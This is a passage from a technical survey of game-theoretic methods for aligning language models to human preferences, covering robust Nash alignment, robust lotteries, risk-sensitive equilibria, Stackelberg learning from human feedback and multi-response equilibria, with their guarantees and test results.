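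Without the penalties, this game is fairly easy to solve. We can consider one opposing response at a time, and finding the worst matrix for each is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. With the penalties, the opponent's best reply is a mixture that depends on the matrix. Substituting that reply means we have to minimize a concave function of the matrix, so a search can get stuck at a local minimum. Ahmed and colleagues note that such problems are NP-hard in general, although they don't prove that this one is.

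They instead solve a proxy game that replaces the budget with a price γ. If D is the total divergence of the chosen matrix from the estimate, the payoff becomes

J(π, π'; P) + γ(D − ρ).

The opponent can now choose almost any matrix but incurs a penalty for moving away from the estimate. The game has four players. The trained policy and the coefficient of this penalty are adjusted to raise the payoff, while the opposing policy and the matrix are adjusted to lower it. If the coefficient is always at least 1/(4β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, the opponent's minimization problem no longer has local minima that are not global.

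All four players update at once, and each uses its last two gradients to predict the next one. After T rounds, the average policy is within about 1/√T + ργ_min of the best worst-case payoff, where γ_min is the smallest allowed value of γ. The proxy game alone converges at rate 1/T, but the proof keeps every win probability at least δ away from 0 and 1, which adds an error of δ and multiplies the number of rounds by 1/δ. Setting δ to about 1/√T balances these two effects.

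The other term, ργ_min, doesn't shrink with more rounds. Because γ_min must be at least 1/(4β), ργ_min reaches 1 when β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, which makes the guarantee uninformative. Assuming also that the ideal price always lies within the allowed range removes this term.

### Tests of robust Nash alignment

Ahmed and colleagues first tested the idea on 60 artificial games with β = 0.05. Each game had three responses in a cycle, with one margin of 0.015 to 0.04 and two of 0.25 to 0.4. They solved the opponent's problem directly instead of using the four-player algorithm. With budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, robust training raised the worst-case payoff by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 over the ordinary penalized equilibrium, at least 91% of the possible improvement.

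A budget of about 0.003 is enough to erase the slim margin. The larger budgets allow much larger changes, since turning a 75% win into a tie takes only 0.144. The gains at 0.2 and 0.4 therefore include protection against large errors. But the policy trained with a budget of 0.4 was too cautious when the matrix could change by only 0.05, and it did worse than the ordinary equilibrium in all 60 games.

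In the next test, a language model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 prompts from IMDb film reviews. Three scoring rules simulated groups of people who like detailed, concise or balanced writing, and the estimated matrix gave the groups equal weight. Ahmed and colleagues then drew 600 other mixes of the groups. The robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the ordinary one for 77% to 99% of these mixes, depending on the settings.

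Robustness alone can't explain the highest of these shares, near 99%. One policy's win probability against another is a weighted average over the groups, so it changes linearly with the mix. No policy beats a true equilibrium under the equal mix, so a rival could beat it under at most about half of the nearby mixes. The high share could also reflect exact ties, which counted as successes, and the KL penalty, which allows a policy further from the reference model to beat the penalized equilibrium even under the equal mix.

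The last test trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, using PairRM's preferences. Three larger language models not used in training then judged the robust model's summaries against those of a model trained with Nash-MD. Across two training budgets and three judges, the robust model won between 58% and 73% of the time in five of the six comparisons and 49% in the other. This is better evidence that the method helps when the judge changes, although neither budget was better for all three judges. The training used a sampled version of the algorithm that the theorems don't cover.

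### When the mix of people changes

A preference matrix can also mislead when it describes the wrong mix of people. Khalaf and colleagues assume that each group's matrix is known but that the groups' shares of the population may change. Their "robust lottery" is the one with the best worst case over all plausible shares and all opponents. They use it to choose among language models, but the same calculation works for responses to one prompt if each group has its own preference matrix.

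In one of their examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%. If slightly more than half the votes come from English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner, and the ordinary equilibrium always selects it, even though Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it 80% of the time.

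If the shares could be anything, the robust lottery selects model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. No model beats this lottery more than 60% of the time in either group. English speakers are slightly worse off than before, because model 1 now beats the lottery 60% of the time among them, whereas no model beat the old choice more than half the time.

A radius ρ sets the lottery's level of protection by allowing up to a fraction ρ of the population to move between groups. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary equilibrium, and at ρ = 1 any mix of groups is possible. The problem is a single linear program whose size grows with the number of models times the number of groups, so it is much easier to solve than the game of Ahmed and colleagues.

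Robust lotteries keep several properties of the equilibrium. If an option loses to no other under any allowed mix, always selecting it is a robust lottery. Adding inferior copies of an option doesn't change the weights of the others. But robust lotteries are not population-consistent. The rule may select the same lottery for two groups separately but a different one for the groups combined.

Khalaf and colleagues also show how to set ρ when the shares come from a sample of n votes, and they bound the resulting loss by a quantity that shrinks like 1/√n. This bound isn't a reason to prefer the robust lottery, because a similar argument gives the ordinary equilibrium a bound half as large. The argument works because small errors in the shares can increase that equilibrium's loss only slightly.

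The case for robust lotteries is stronger when groups really disagree. On the LMArena votes, grouped by language, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 reduced the weight of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 36% and divided the rest among DeepSeek R1 (30%), an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick (27%) and Claude Opus 4 (7%). On votes that Khalaf and colleagues held out for testing, a larger ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between training and test win rates also fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.

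### When the average hides bad cases

The ordinary payoff is an average, so a response that beats every opponent half the time scores the same as one that always beats half its opponents and always loses to the rest. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average of the worst quarter of outcomes.

Which response looks best can depend on the measure. In the running example, c has the highest average win rate against the uniform policy, at 57%. But a player who cared only about the worst third of cases, when each response faces its strongest opponent, would choose b, which wins 40% of the time in those cases, compared with 30% for c and 10% for a.

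With a KL penalty, the equilibrium condition keeps its earlier form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y, π)/β),

where R(y, π) is the risk-adjusted win rate of y against π. The adjusted payoffs no longer have to sum to 1, which might seem to rule out self-play with a single policy. But both players still evaluate every response in the same way, up to a constant, and Horwitz and colleagues prove that they play the same policy at equilibrium. The extragradient method converges to it at a linear rate if β is more than 2λ, where λ measures how much the risk adjustment distorts the game. Caring more about bad cases can therefore require a stronger penalty.

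Risk measures are also harder to estimate than averages. With a small sample, the estimate is usually biased, and more training steps don't remove the bias. Horwitz and colleagues track this bias during training and subtract it. In a simulation with 15 samples per update, the correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 50.

Tests of the approach used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses separately for helpfulness and harm. A model won only if a judge preferred its response and that response was safer than its opponent's. On the worst eighth of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37% of the time, compared with 27% for a similar model trained on average win rates. On prompts involving the most severe harms, the figures were 61% and 57%.

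The worst eighth of 100 prompts is only about a dozen, and the 37% and 27% figures are each uncertain by about 10 points. On the most severe prompts, only one of the five risk-sensitive models did better than the ordinary one. The results are encouraging, but they don't directly test the equilibrium's guarantee, because training gave more weight to the opponent's strongest responses, while the test measured performance on the hardest prompts.

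### Taking turns

A mixed equilibrium can give different answers to the same prompt, which is sometimes undesirable. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids this by having the players take turns. A leader offers a response y, and a follower sees it and offers another, y'. The leader tries to maximize P(y ≻ y'), and the follower tries to minimize it.

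The follower sees the leader's actual response, not just the probabilities it was drawn from, so the leader gains nothing by randomizing. Without KL penalties, the leader can always return the response with the highest win probability against its strongest opponent. In the running example, this is b, which wins 40% of the time against a, whereas players in the simultaneous game have to randomize. With penalties on both players, the solution is unique, but the leader's policy is random.

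If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader returns it, just as the equilibrium does. Otherwise, the leader can choose a poor response. Suppose the sample also contains a response that wins 48% of the time against each of a, b and c. It loses to every other candidate, so the equilibrium never returns it. But the leader always does, because the response's worst result is 48% and b's is only 40%.

The follower can also be used on its own to improve a response when a user asks for another version. Starting from b in the running example, it returns a, then c, then b again. Pásztor and colleagues consider a population split evenly among the three rankings that form a cycle. A user from this population has a 56% chance of seeing their favorite response in two independent draws from the equilibrium, and a 70% chance in three. With a leader and a follower, the chances are 67% in two responses and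 100% in three.

The advantage comes entirely from not repeating a response, since drawing from the equilibrium without repeats would give the same 67% and 100%. When there is a Condorcet winner, the follower's best reply is to repeat it, because any other response would lose to it more than half the time. The follower then doesn't help users who dislike the majority's choice.

In practice, a single language model plays both roles. As the follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's answer and a request to improve that answer. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way on prompts from HelpSteer2 and used a preference model to compare the results. The leader's answers were about as good as those of a model trained with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of the time. The follower's answers beat the Nash-MD model's 59.4% of the time and the leader's 60.5%.

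The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. The preference model favored the follower's revisions over the originals 80% of the time for the untrained Qwen model and 60% for the Nash-MD model. When the Nash-MD model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49% of the time, so asking a model for an improvement isn't enough without training it to revise. But each revision takes a second generation, so a fairer comparison would let the Nash-MD model generate two answers and keep the better one.

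The results were mixed for a larger model with 8 billion parameters. Training raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the leader's score rose from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower's fell to 61.9%.

### Several responses for one user

Some systems show a user several responses and let them pick one. If the system draws k responses from the equilibrium, they may all be the same. For example, if 51% of people prefer response u to response v and 49% prefer v, the equilibrium always returns u, so 49% of people won't see the response they prefer, however many are drawn.

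Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, measure success by how often a user likes at least one of the k responses as much as a rival's single response. They use this kind of near tie to prove that, for any k, draws from the equilibrium may succeed barely more than half the time. They then change the game to reward variety. In the new game, k + 1 players each offer one response, and a player wins only if the user strictly prefers its response to all the others.

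With k = 2, there are three players. Suppose the other two each return u with probability q. A player who returns u wins if both of the others return v and the user is among the 51%. A player who returns v wins if both return u and the user is among the 49%. The two choices are equally good when

0.51 (1 − q)² = 0.49 q²,

so q is about 0.505. If a system draws two responses from this policy, a rival offering u or v beats both only 12.5% of the time. The pair therefore succeeds 87.5% of the time, compared with 51% for two draws from the ordinary equilibrium.

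Less evenly matched draws can also help when the ordinary equilibrium is already mixed. An example is the group in which 30% rank a over b over c, 30% rank b over c over a, 25% rank c over a over b, and 15% rank c over b over a.

| Policy | a | b | c | Success of two draws against the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium | 29% | 57% | 14% | 68% |
| Three-player equilibrium | 29% | 34% | 37% | 82% |

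The three-player equilibrium returns c, the most common first choice, more often than any other response, because a user who sees two responses needs to like only one of them.

In general, k draws from a symmetric equilibrium of the (k + 1)-player game succeed at least k/(k + 1) of the time. If all k + 1 players draw independently from the equilibrium policy, at most one draw can be strictly the best, and all are equally likely to be, so each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching at equilibrium, so any rival response beats all k of the other draws at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

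No method can guarantee more for every population. Suppose there are very many responses and people rank them at random. Any method that offers two responses will then rarely include the rival's, and each of the three is equally likely to be the user's favorite, so the rival wins about a third of the time. If the rival offers ℓ responses instead of one, the guarantee falls to (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1), because the chance that any of them wins is at most the sum of their separate chances.

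Independent draws can still repeat a response, so choosing the whole set together can do better. In the 51–49 example, showing u and v would satisfy everyone. For the group in the table, a suitably weighted random choice among the three possible pairs succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 82% for independent draws. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws for training because a language model already generates one response at a time, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k. But with 64 candidates and k = 2, there are only 2,016 pairs, so a linear program could choose among them.

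Either approach needs more than a preference matrix, because the payoff depends on how often people prefer a response to all the others at once. The group in the table, where 30% rank a first, has the same pairwise win probabilities as another group where only 15% do. A rival offering a would beat the pair b and c 30% of the time in the first group and 15% in the second. To tell the groups apart, a developer has to ask people to choose among three responses or fit a model of individual rankings.

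Cai and Zheng also prove that self-play can reach the guarantee. The method only has to limit each player's regret, which avoids the usual difficulty of solving games with more than two players. As in two-player self-play, the system picks one of the saved policies at random for each prompt, then draws all k responses from it. About 1/ε² rounds are enough to come within ε of k/(k + 1). The paper is purely theoretical, so it is unclear how well a trained language model would do.

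### More opponents in training

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO) also uses more than two players, but its aim is to make training more stable. Training against one opponent at a time can make a policy oscillate, so MNPO compares it with several opponents at once, such as earlier versions of itself. With n players, the update is

π_i(y) ∝ [∏ π_j(y)]^(1/(n−1)) exp( η · average of P(y ≻ π_j) ),

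where the product and the average run over the other players. A response gains probability if it does well against the opponents on average. If all players have the same policy, this is exactly the multiplicative-weights update for two players. The theoretical guarantee is also similar, with the average policy approaching equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T.

Cai and Zheng point out that a policy can do well on average against several opponents without doing well against all of them together. The ordinary two-player equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the MNPO game, and drawing k responses from it can still produce k copies of the majority's favorite. However, MNPO outperformed earlier two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks, so training against varied opponents may be more effective. But when the opponents are different models, the game is no longer symmetric, and the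 convergence guarantee doesn't apply.
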